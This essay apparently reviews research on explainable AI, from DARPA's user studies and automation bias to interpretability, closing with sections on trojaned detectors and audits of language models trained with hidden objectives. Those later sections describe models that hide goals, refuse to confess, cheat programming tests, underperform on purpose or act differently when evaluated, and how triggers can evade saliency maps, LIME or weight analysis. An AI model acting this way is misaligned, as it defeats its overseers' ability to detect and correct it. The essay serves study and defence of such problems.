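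The shorter list is more coherent and closer to the questions Gunning put to DARPA's bidders in 2016. Two of those questions were when a system fails and how to correct an error. Correction earned only "extra credit" then, but it is now part of the main question. The outline keeps the demand for causes but mentions neither internal mechanisms nor operators. A team could look for a cause in the model's activations or in the record of its inputs and actions, and either approach would fit the headings.

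AI Forge has had little time to change what researchers do. An earlier version of GovSignals' page, which listed three research areas, showed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. NSF says the agencies will revisit the challenges every six months, while each award lasts twelve months. DARPA may therefore rewrite or drop a challenge before a funded team finishes its project, which gives researchers a reason to propose work they were already doing.

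## Experiments on whether explanations help the people who use them

DARPA wants AI Forge to give operators causal accounts of what a model does, but only experiments with people can show whether such accounts improve their decisions. The agency's earlier Explainable AI program ran many of these experiments. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from July 2021, Turek counts about 12,700 participants in the program's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through an experiment, in person or by video. The other 10,800 worked alone, for instance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Recruiting online makes large samples affordable, but online workers have little in common with an analyst who does the same job every day and has to answer for mistakes.

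### What DARPA measured

Gunning and Aha accepted that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but insisted that researchers had to judge an explanation by how much it helped its users. DARPA's framework had five kinds of measure:

- Satisfaction is the user's own rating of how clear and useful the explanation is.
- The mental model is the user's understanding of the system, including the ability to predict what it will do.
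- Task performance is how well the user does the job with the system's help.
- Trust here means calibrated reliance on the system.
- Correctability is whether the user can find and fix the system's errors.

A later list in the same article leaves out correctability and adds "explanation goodness", which researchers judge against criteria without needing users. Satisfaction is also easy to measure, because it needs only a questionnaire. To measure trust, however, researchers must know when the system was wrong and record what the user did each time.

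The evaluation plan had four conditions. Participants would use the new system with full, partial or no explanations, or use an ordinary system that could not produce explanations. Without the no-explanation condition, evaluators could not have told whether an improvement over the ordinary system came from the explanations or from a better model.

The Naval Research Laboratory scored only the design of each team's study, so a well-designed study could earn a high score even if it found that the explanations were useless. This gave teams less reason to choose an easy test, but the scores do not measure how well the explanations worked.

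Turek lists several lessons from the studies. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and they were more helpful when the AI was wrong. The mental effort of interpreting them could also make people perform worse. The slides give no effect sizes for these lessons, so readers can learn what the managers believed but can't check whether the evidence supports it.

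One of Turek's examples shows that people can do well on one measure and worse on another. The Rutgers team and GE Healthcare showed radiologists examples chosen to teach them how an algorithm detects a collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury. The radiologists were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at identifying the condition. This is a good result for the mental model and would help someone testing the algorithm, but a doctor treating patients needs to identify the condition correctly.

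### Explaining a tank that plays a game

In an experiment for the program, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues at Oregon State University recruited 124 people, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course (*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 2019). Participants watched an agent, software that chooses its own actions, control a tank in a simple war game. Each turn, the tank had to attack something in one of four quadrants. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies were damaged.

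The researchers divided participants into four groups. A control group saw only the game and the agent's actions. A second group also saw saliency maps, which showed how much the agent's estimates changed when the software altered an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy. A third group saw reward bars instead of the maps, and the fourth saw both.

Reward bars show how much each type of reward adds to or subtracts from an action's estimated score. For each action a in a game state s, the agent estimates a future score Q(s,a), then picks the action with the highest one. Anderson and colleagues trained it to calculate this score as a sum, Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a), where each c is a type of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. If attacking a fort has bars of +150 and −40, its total is 110, so the agent will prefer it to attacking a tank with a total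 of 90. Because the bars display the numbers the agent uses to choose, they are more faithful than a surrogate model or an explanation made up afterwards.

Participants predicted each of the agent's 14 decisions before seeing its choice and any explanation. At the end they described in writing how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions mainly on four basic concepts, worth 25% each.

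People who saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (F(1,59) = 8.37, p = 0.005). This F value implies that the explanations accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores among the 61 people in those two groups, a moderate effect. Among all participants, seeing reward bars accounted for about 5% of the variation. Seeing saliency maps accounted for about 2%, and the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086).

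Predictions were much less consistent. On three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations had the lowest accuracy and the control group the highest. On one of them, some people with both explanations tried to combine everything they had seen, while a control participant correctly guessed that the tank would attack the enemy with the lowest health. People with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, against 10 for the other three groups combined, even though everyone had at least eight minutes per decision. The hypothetical Australian commander, who has ninety seconds to decide on a target, could not use an explanation that takes this long to read.

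The reward bars also exposed a fault that was invisible in the agent's behaviour. The agent expected heavy penalties for hitting its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy, because during training it had sometimes attacked friends at random. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia". Only eight people noticed it, all of whom had seen the bars, but most people who saw the bars missed it. An alignment researcher would value this discovery more than a small gain in average scores, because the fault might affect the agent's choices in a different game.

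Saliency maps can also expose faults. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), 31 Oregon State students watched two agents play the video game Breakout. One agent had learned to rely on extra "hint" pixels in the picture. The two agents' play looked nearly identical, but after seeing saliency maps, 67.7% of the students said that the faulty agent was attending to the hints. Only 58.1% correctly said that the other agent had the more robust strategy. Some students therefore saw what the faulty agent was attending to but did not conclude that this was a problem.

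### An Army review method applied to AI

The Oregon State team came to think that people needed a procedure for using explanations as well as the explanations. In *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) adapted the after-action review, which the US Army had developed in the mid-1970s. In these reviews, soldiers discuss what was supposed to happen in an exercise, what did happen, why, and what to change. The adapted version has seven steps for assessing an AI agent. At each decision, the user predicts what should happen, watches what does happen, studies the explanation, and writes down why the agent acted as it did and how it could improve.

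They tested the procedure on an agent that played a strategy game built with StarCraft II. The agent planned by searching a tree of possible moves, and users could inspect parts of the tree. In an earlier study with 22 students, the 11 who saw such trees made 48 remarks that drew on the explanations, while the other 11, who saw only the agent's immediate options, made 20.

In the main experiment, experienced players looked for ten known flaws in the agent's reasoning. Everyone had the same explanations, but only some followed the review procedure. Those who did filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found a significantly larger share of the ten flaws, and a significantly larger share of their reports were correct.

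This is one of the clearest cases of the military shaping research on explanation through its own practices as well as its funding. It also brought the research closer to what alignment needs, because participants looked for systematic flaws in the agent, as a tester would, rather than deciding whether to accept one recommendation, as an analyst would. Turek reports a related result from Carnegie Mellon, where a person using an explanation tool to identify models with trojans outperformed the automated detectors available in September 2020.

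### How a satisfying explanation can lower accuracy

An operator on duty usually must accept or reject one output at a time. Suppose each analyst reviews 100 frames that the truck detector has labelled "truck" or "no truck", and the detector is right about 80 of them. Researchers then add a highlight showing which part of each frame influenced the label, and the analysts' average satisfaction rises from 3.1 to 4.2 out of 5. The invented figures below show what happens to their decisions.

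| | No highlight | With highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels the analyst accepts, out of 80 | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong labels the analyst overrides, out of 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Frames the team gets right, out of 100 | 84 | 82 |

The highlight usually falls on something that looks like a truck, so it reassures the analyst even when the label is wrong. The analyst rejects fewer correct labels but accepts eight more incorrect ones, and the team becomes slightly less accurate than before.

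The team's accuracy is p·a + (1 − p)·r, where p is the detector's accuracy, a is the share of correct labels the analyst accepts and r is the share of wrong labels the analyst overrides. If the analyst's habits stay the same and the detector is right 90% of the time, the highlight raises the team's accuracy from 85.75% to 88.5%. If the detector is right only 60% of the time, perhaps because the trucks have moved onto asphalt, the highlight lowers it from 80.5% to 69%. An explanation that improves accuracy in a test on familiar footage can therefore reduce it when conditions change.

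Experiments outside DARPA's program had found similar effects by 2021. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people an AI about as accurate as they were and asked them to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make the person and AI together more accurate.

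In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices using models that made identical predictions but differed in how much of their workings people could see. People who could see a simple model's formula were better at predicting its output. But those who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in rather than because they trusted the model too much. This happened even though the formula was a completely faithful explanation.

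These findings are hard to reconcile with Turek's lesson that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, though both could be true for different tasks. An explanation can expose an error if the user knows what a good reason looks like, as when a heat map highlights the road instead of the truck, but not if the error comes with a plausible reason.

### What the pooled experiments find

Experiments often produce conflicting results, so a meta-analysis, which combines their results statistically, is more informative. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pools 27 articles in which people classified things such as images or texts. People performed 0.52 standard deviations better with AI advice and explanations than with no help. They performed only 0.09 standard deviations better than people given the same kind of advice without explanations,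 based on 7,706 participants.

If people's accuracy in a task had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would be less than one point. The true effect may be even smaller. Haag graded each study for risk of bias, based on problems such as unclear random assignment and the removal of participants after the experiment had started. In the studies with the lowest risk, explanations added 0.05 standard deviations, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk.

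The differences between forms of explanation were small enough to be due to chance. Methods that mark the important inputs, including saliency maps, added 0.11 standard deviations, similar examples added 0.07, and counterfactual cases had an effect of −0.02. Benefits in some cases and harms in others could cancel out in these averages, but the results give a buyer no reason to assume that an explanation display will improve decisions.

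Haag excluded studies in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, to help them learn for the next one. The average is therefore weak evidence about after-action reviews, where the Oregon State team found its largest benefit. Most experiments also give people little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines 74 studies of people working with AI. The typical study had one session of about 30 decisions and no practice, and only ten studies had any condition in which people found out whether they had been right.

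Armed forces can train operators for much longer than a laboratory can, which might make explanations more useful. But an analyst may wait months to find out whether a vehicle was really a military truck, or never find out, and without that feedback people can hardly learn when to trust a system.

The order in which users see a system's strengths and weaknesses also affects how much they rely on it. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw the system do well early relied on it too much and made significantly more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses early made fewer errors but underestimated it. Sales demonstrations normally start with what a product does well, so they could lead military users to overestimate it, which is more dangerous than underestimating it.

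Users also differ in how they respond to the same explanation. Cau and Spano (2025) measured people's "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy thinking hard. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of individual decisions reduced over-reliance among people with a low need for cognition but increased it among people with a high need. This surprising result comes from one experiment and needs repeating before anyone designs displays around personality. It suggests that choosing thoughtful operators won't by itself protect against a misleading explanation.

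### Automation bias among cadets and the public

Military organisations have a more basic worry about how people respond to a machine's advice. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Calibrated reliance means avoiding both errors.

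Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias and aversion to AI in national security decisions among 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge overestimate their competence. Responses also depended on whether the researchers described the source of advice as highly competent, so the way a system is described can change how people use it.

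In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment*). Each person tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The design records both when people abandon a right answer because of bad advice and when they keep a wrong one despite good advice.

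Officers might rely on machines because they have to decide quickly, or their training might make them more careful. The cadets were less prone to both errors than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching about AI and high-stakes decisions is a likely cause, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

Causes other than training are plausible. The academy selects its students, and fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey. The public also answered at least two years earlier, before many people had much experience with chatbots. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Testing the same cadets before and after a course would give much stronger evidence about the effect of training.

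The cadet experiment compared sources of advice and did not test explanations, but it suggests that training may be another way to achieve what DARPA wanted from them. Nobody seems to have compared the two directly by giving some soldiers an explanation display, others a few hours of practice with feedback on the system's errors, and a third group both. A defence ministry would learn more about where to spend its money from that experiment than from another comparison of saliency maps.

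Two studies by the US National Intelligence University (NIU, 2023) found that people's decisions depended partly on the format in which an AI presented its recommendations and on whether they considered themselves experts on the subject. The format can therefore affect an analyst's judgement without explaining anything about the model.

Too little trust in a system can be as deadly as too much. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. A display designed only to make operators more sceptical would not have helped them.

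AI agents that carry out many steps make the operator's task even harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that these systems produce plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can review them, so people start approving requests without paying close attention. It also argues that long-term use of automation erodes the skills that supervision requires. The paper relies on earlier research and reports no new experiment, but it identifies a gap in the evidence, because an experiment with 30 decisions in one session cannot show what happens to an operator after six months.

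### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

DARPA's program required experiments with users, but most researchers in the field don't have to run them. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to measure how often researchers do so anyway. The team works at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and the Pentagon's research and engineering office funded the study through an Air Force contract.

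With a librarian's help, the researchers searched the titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of research papers, for terms such as "explainable AI" and "interpretable machine learning". They excluded reviews, workshop papers and non-English papers, which left 18,254. A narrower search kept only the 253 that also contained a phrase such as "human experiment", "user feedback" or "end-user evaluation". Three people read each one, removed 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their method on people. Those 128 make up 0.7% of the 18,254 papers.

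The true share is almost certainly higher, because the narrower search did not include "user study" or "participants". For example, the abstract of the Oregon State paper by Anderson and colleagues describes "a user study" with 124 participants but contains none of the required terms for explainable AI, so the search would miss the paper entirely. The summary by Dodge and colleagues, also from Oregon State, mentions XAI but uses none of the search's phrases about human testing. If Scopus lists that paper, it counts among the 99% without a human test, although it reports several.

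Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would only raise their figure for papers that test explanations with people from under 1% to 7%. They cite earlier reviews that found higher rates by reading papers instead of relying on a search. One review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences found that one in five included an evaluation with users. Another found user tests in eight of 25 papers on explaining agents that learn by trial and error. These reviews suggest that a clear majority of papers on explanation include no test with people, but that "fewer than 1%" greatly exaggerates the problem.

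The quality of the 128 studies is also a concern. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many used college students in place of pilots, doctors or security experts. Many asked people only whether they found the system explainable, which measures satisfaction at best. Suh and colleagues accept that some work doesn't need testing with people, including research that uses explanations to understand a system's mechanisms. This includes much of mechanistic interpretability, where a causal intervention on the model is usually a better check than participants' opinions.

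Judging by these numbers, DARPA's vocabulary seems to have spread much further than its insistence on testing explanations with users. Thousands of papers use the name XAI, and many promise the understanding and trust that DARPA asked for, but most give no evidence that anyone understood a system better or trusted it more appropriately. This is probably because DARPA could make a user study a condition of funding, whereas a researcher with other funding can publish a new saliency method with a few pictures and some measurements on a model. A user study requires ethical approval and months of recruiting, and its result may be disappointing.

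This doesn't prove that the program failed to change research habits. Suh and colleagues did not separate papers by funder, so it is impossible to tell from their figures whether DARPA-funded researchers tested explanations more often than others. There is also little data from before the program to compare with. None of the 23 papers at a workshop on explainable AI in 2017, the year DARPA's teams started work, included a test with people. Workshop papers are usually less complete than papers at leading conferences, so the later figure of one in five may not reflect a real improvement.

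Some people who had worked on the program did continue this kind of testing. Clancey lists articles that the psychology team's members published after the program ended, including one from 2023 on the "minimum necessary rigor" for experiments on people working with AI. Dodge moved to Pennsylvania State University and Anderson to IBM, and both worked on a later study with 69 participants. In that study, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues warn that the usual way of scoring people's predictions of what an AI will do, one of the measures DARPA had asked its teams to use, can mislead. They use a measure called "loss in value", which, as its name suggests, takes account of how much value is lost through a wrong prediction instead of treating all errors equally.

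## Whether operator explanations and mechanistic understanding serve the same purpose

User studies can show whether an explanation improves people's decisions, but researchers who rely on them assume that this is what explanations are for. An alignment researcher may instead study a model to learn whether anyone should use it at all. If these purposes differ, the Pentagon could spend heavily on displays for analysts without helping alignment much, however good the displays became. The argument that they differ rests on four contrasts.

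| | Operator-facing explanation | Mechanistic understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Someone on duty, often short of time | A specialist with weeks or months |
| What it explains | One output | What the model would do in any situation |
| Test of success | Calibrated reliance | Correct predictions of what happens after a change to the input or the model's internals |
| Assumed fault | An honest mistake | A model that behaves well only when people test it |

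Afroogh and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They use "explanation attempt" for an effort to make a model's decisions understandable to users so that they trust it, and "interpretation attempt" for an effort to work out how the model operates internally. These distinctions fit the analyst watching drone video better than they fit armed forces as a whole, where many other people also have to understand AI systems.

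### Objections to the four contrasts

Armed forces employ accident investigators, weapons testers and counter-intelligence officers, who often have weeks to study a problem. Suppose a detector labels a bus as a military truck and an aircraft attacks the bus. Investigators need to know whether the detector had learned a bad shortcut or someone had planted a trojan, because engineers should retrain it in the first case, while every model from the same supplier is suspect in the second. They can't determine which happened from a picture of the bus with the influential regions highlighted.

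AI companies already carry out investigations of this kind. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing need at Anthropic for "forensic investigation" and "root-cause analysis" after Claude and other AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems. Many of these investigations depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A military investigator would ask the same question, so the distinction is between operating a system and investigating it, rather than between the military and alignment research.

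Such inquiries also start from a single action, which weakens the contrast between explaining one output and explaining a whole model. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) gives a simpler example of a mechanistic explanation of one answer. When someone asks a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". Conversely, DARPA's end users wanted to know when a system would fail, which they can't learn from one frame. But an analyst can use an explanation of one frame even if nobody can generalise it, whereas an alignment researcher needs to understand far more than one answer.

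The tests of success overlap too. DARPA's teams measured whether users could predict a system's behaviour, and *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) judges explanations of language models in much the same way, by whether they help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. Even so, an explanation can serve one purpose but not the other. A display that turned red whenever a frame showed asphalt might help analysts judge very well when to rely on a detector without teaching anyone how the detector works. Tracing the detector's response to road surfaces layer by layer might not change any of the analysts' decisions.

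The contrast between honest mistakes and deception seems the most important for alignment. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares looking for deception in a model's outward behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which can be informative but is "very obviously unreliable". Displays for operators usually assume that the system's mistakes are honest. But enemies would like to tamper with the armed forces' models, and a trojaned model behaves well in tests. Counter-intelligence officers therefore have as much reason as alignment researchers to distrust a model's good behaviour.

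The resemblance is limited, because a trojan has an author and usually a fixed trigger that testers can confirm once they find it, while a bad aim that a model acquired during training might have neither. A single bad action wouldn't prove that the model has such an aim. A model that writes a security hole into monitoring software may be sabotaging the software or may be confused, and the two cases call for quite different responses.

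Operators and specialists rarely need the same explanation, even when they serve the same mission, but some advocates treat their needs as a single problem. The FAS policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites a national commission's warning that operators will not use AI systems that behave unpredictably, and recommends research on the internals of models as part of the remedy. Such research helps operators only if someone turns the findings into a repair or a limit on use, a step the memo leaves out. Operators can also come to rely on a system because it has a good record, without knowing anything about its internals.

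### A trojan that analysts almost never meet

Suppose someone has planted a trojan in the truck detector that makes it label a truck as a civilian bus when a certain symbol appears on the truck's roof. The symbol appears in one image in 100,000. An analyst who reviews 5,000 images has about a 4.9% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁵⁰⁰⁰).

If the detector is right about 90% of all other images, the trojan lowers its overall accuracy from 90% to 89.9991%. Every measure in DARPA's framework could still look excellent, because nearly all the images behind those scores lack the symbol. Analysts could find the explanations clear, predict the detector's answers, work accurately and rely on the detector to the right degree.

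A larger study is of limited help. If twenty analysts each review a different 5,000 images, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will see the symbol. But they will also see about 10,000 ordinary mistakes, and they have no reason to single out the one involving the symbol. Testers who collect random images would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance of including the symbol.

The average rate is also a poor guide to the danger, because the enemy decides when the symbol appears. The symbol could be absent for a year and then appear on every truck in a convoy on the morning of an attack.

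### What a saliency map could reveal

Of every 100,000 images, 99,999 contain no symbol for a saliency map to highlight. On one of these, the map might mark a truck's cab and wheels, and this might be a perfectly faithful account of that output. It still wouldn't reveal the fault, which is in a computation that the image didn't activate.

On the remaining image, a good map would highlight the roof. Researchers have had reasons to doubt such maps since at least 2018, when Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods produced similar maps for a normally trained network and for one trained on scrambled labels. A network trained on scrambled labels can't learn what distinguishes a truck. If its map still highlights a truck's cab, the map reflects what is in the picture more than how the network decides. *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) cites this result and later work in which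 researchers deliberately built models whose maps highlighted irrelevant regions.

Lin and colleagues then used trojans to test the saliency maps directly. Because they had planted the triggers, they knew which pixels caused each wrong label and didn't need people to judge the results. They applied seven methods to 36 trojaned image models. In one example, a yellow square in the corner of a photograph of a harvester made a model label it "tench", a kind of fish, but the saliency map highlighted some hay.

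They also replaced the highlighted region with pixels from the original photograph and checked whether the network then gave the right label. In one network, where the trigger was a small square in the corner, it did so 98% of the time for the surrogate method LIME and 73% of the time for a plain gradient map. With a square three times as wide, the figures fell to 60% and 24%. Only one of the seven methods could uncover the whole trigger, and it required just black-box access. For these methods, access to the network's internals did not guarantee a more faithful explanation.

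*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li et al., 2023) tested 16 saliency methods on images that contained a trigger. Most struggled to beat an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using any information about the network. An analyst who happened to see a truck marked with a trigger symbol could therefore look at a saliency map and still miss the symbol.

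### What a surrogate could reveal

An engineer might fit a surrogate to the detector's outputs on a large collection of footage. Suppose the surrogate copied the detector perfectly except that it ignored the symbol, and so left out the only behaviour that an enemy cares about. It would still agree with the detector on 99.999% of images, which is the usual measure of a surrogate's accuracy.

LIME could do better on the one image with the symbol, because it fits a separate surrogate to each image. The label would return to "truck" in every copy that hid the roof, so the roof would get a large coefficient. This would be a useful clue if somebody had chosen to explain that image.

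LIME's altered copies, with blank patches over parts of the scene, look unlike real footage, so a model can learn to distinguish them and behave normally on them. In 2020, researchers used this weakness to make biased models look unbiased when explained with surrogate methods. An attacker might similarly train the detector to respond to the symbol only when no part of the image is blank.

### What an inspection of the internals could reveal

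Casper and colleagues point out that a method that relies on a dataset can only describe how a model treats features in that dataset. They therefore tested seven methods that create images from scratch. They planted 12 trojans in an image network, including a smiley face that produced the label "bullfrog" and a fork that produced "cicada". Most of the trojans required altering only one training image in 3,000.

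The most successful of the seven methods adjusts an image generator until it produces a patch that pushes the network towards a chosen label, and a person then guesses from the patch what the trigger might be. For the truck detector, testers would ask for patches that make the network label trucks as civilian buses, and would hope to see something like the painted symbol. These methods found more than the saliency maps did, without needing a picture of the trigger, but Casper and colleagues still saw much room for improvement. Success would not prove much about harder problems either. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which used the same benchmark, calls finding trojans "a basic sanity check" for interpretability tools.

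*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses a known trigger to find a corresponding direction in the activations of a widely used type of image network, then uses that direction to remove the trojan. Testers who had discovered the painted symbol could do the same with the truck detector, then check that it labelled marked trucks correctly. Finding the direction without already knowing the trigger remains future work.

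Another possibility is to read the trigger from the weights. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), every published method of recovering a trigger runs the model. The paper instead looks for the trigger in the weight changes left by extra training, on the theory that trigger words attract the model's attention. It cites earlier evidence that a model with spare capacity may hide a trojan well enough to defeat weight analysis completely. A clean inspection is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one.

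Rare triggers are a problem for alarms as well. The same paper describes a monitor called Watch the Weights, which flagged 56% to 100% of prompts containing a trigger while raising false alarms on no more than 1% of the others. An image monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every image that contained the symbol. A specialist could sort through them, but an analyst on duty would probably learn to ignore them.

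### Searching for planted flaws in language models

Much of the recent evidence on mechanistic methods comes from auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it. In a 2025 game at Anthropic, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. Amodei reports that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. This shows that the tools can contribute to an audit, but not that the teams needed them.

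In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the exercise repeatable by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. They trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess it. The agent investigated each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation.

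The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% and needed no access to the model's internals. A second language model wrote many fragments of text, and the model under investigation continued them outside its usual chat format, where it was more likely to reveal what it had learned. Five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% among models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. These tools made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations, and they lowered success by more than three percentage points for models with the stronger training against confession. An enemy planting a trojan would presumably choose whichever training made the trojan hardest to find.

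Sparse autoencoders added little overall, though they could make a large difference to a particular audit. One model was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI, and the agent noticed this in only one of 16 attempts by conversation, but in eight when it had an autoencoder's list of active features. Other tools did even better, including black-box ones that succeeded in 15. Investigators, like operators, can also receive the right information and fail to use it. In another audit, the autoencoder revealed features about competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and never identified the cheating.

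The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger model might close part of that gap. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite another auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues studied flaws that nobody had planted. Their system collects surprising behaviour from real conversations, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a model called Gemma misread a short program that defined a function with the parameters "max" and "min", stating the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. The original names had misled the model by suggesting a range that the arithmetic did not produce.

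One test of interpretability tools used thousands of experiments that checked whether editing a conversation changed a model's behaviour. An AI agent read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would change what the model did. Some agents could also use sparse autoencoders or two newer tools that describe a model's activations in ordinary language. None of the tools improved the agents' predictions, and this held for two target models and for agents from three companies.

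The tools usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, one tool's output explicitly stated a cause in only 0.6% of cases. In its AI Forge guide, DARPA made a similar complaint about current methods.

Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agents alter activations, since an agent that could intervene might have run the experiment instead of predicting its outcome. The result is therefore weaker evidence against causal interventions, the methods mechanistic interpretability relies on most. The behaviours were also mostly everyday quirks whose causes a reader could often guess from the conversation, so there was less for a tool to add.

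The same kinds of tools had clearly helped in auditing games with planted flaws. One likely reason is that narrow extra training alters a small, readable part of a model. If so, the evidence that inspecting a model's internals helps is strongest for detecting deliberate tampering in a military supply chain. It is weakest for detecting the aims that worry alignment researchers most, those that emerge during ordinary training. We would expect the reverse if mechanistic methods were mainly useful for alignment and operator-facing explanations were mainly useful for the military.

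### The limits of sparse autoencoders

Even a good sparse autoencoder could miss the trojan in the truck detector, because it too learns from a dataset. If engineers trained one on the detector's activations for 50,000 ordinary images, there would be a 61% chance that none of those images contained the symbol. In that case, nothing in its training would have led it to learn a separate feature for the symbol. The number of concepts in a model is another difficulty. Amodei writes that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

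Researchers disagree about how much priority to give autoencoders. In an update listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for autoencoders on practical tasks and gave the method lower priority. Anthropic's researchers continue to develop autoencoders, and their *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them "a valuable tool".

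Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In an older image network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense to people. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them did. Cammarata, who works for Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability research and tools, calls the argument a working hypothesis. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons in language models are also predictable and easy to describe.

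If this holds for the truck detector, engineers could inspect its neurons directly, but they would still need to look for rare behaviour. One neuron that Tigges and colleagues describe responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes. Similarly, a neuron in the truck detector that usually detects roofs could, in rare cases, respond to a painted symbol, and a short description based on its usual activity would leave this out.

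### Explanations of internals can also mislead

Researchers increasingly use language models to describe a model's internals so that they are easier to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that trains two models together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried some information about it.

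Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used this method to find cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and they checked those cases with other methods. An operator who saw only the model's answers could not have detected this belief, which matters for judging whether a model behaves well only when it is being tested. Agents with the method also did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

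A description can contain false claims even when the activation can be rebuilt from it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that successful rebuilding shows only that the description contains enough information to recover the activation. A description might correctly say that an image shows a vehicle on a road but be wrong about the one detail that matters. The paper examines this by reversing individual claims in the descriptions and checking how the score changes.

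In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims and developed tests of whether the method can reveal, for example, that a model has made something up without saying so. All their measures improved early in training, but longer training made some of the auditing results worse. Training the tool only to rebuild activations more accurately could therefore make it less useful for auditing.

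Automation also makes the research harder to check. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an AI agent that runs experiments on parts of a language model and describes what each part does. On six tasks that people had already studied, its descriptions agreed fairly well with the published ones. But the model behind the agent appeared to have memorised at least one of the published findings, and it could infer others from superficial cues.

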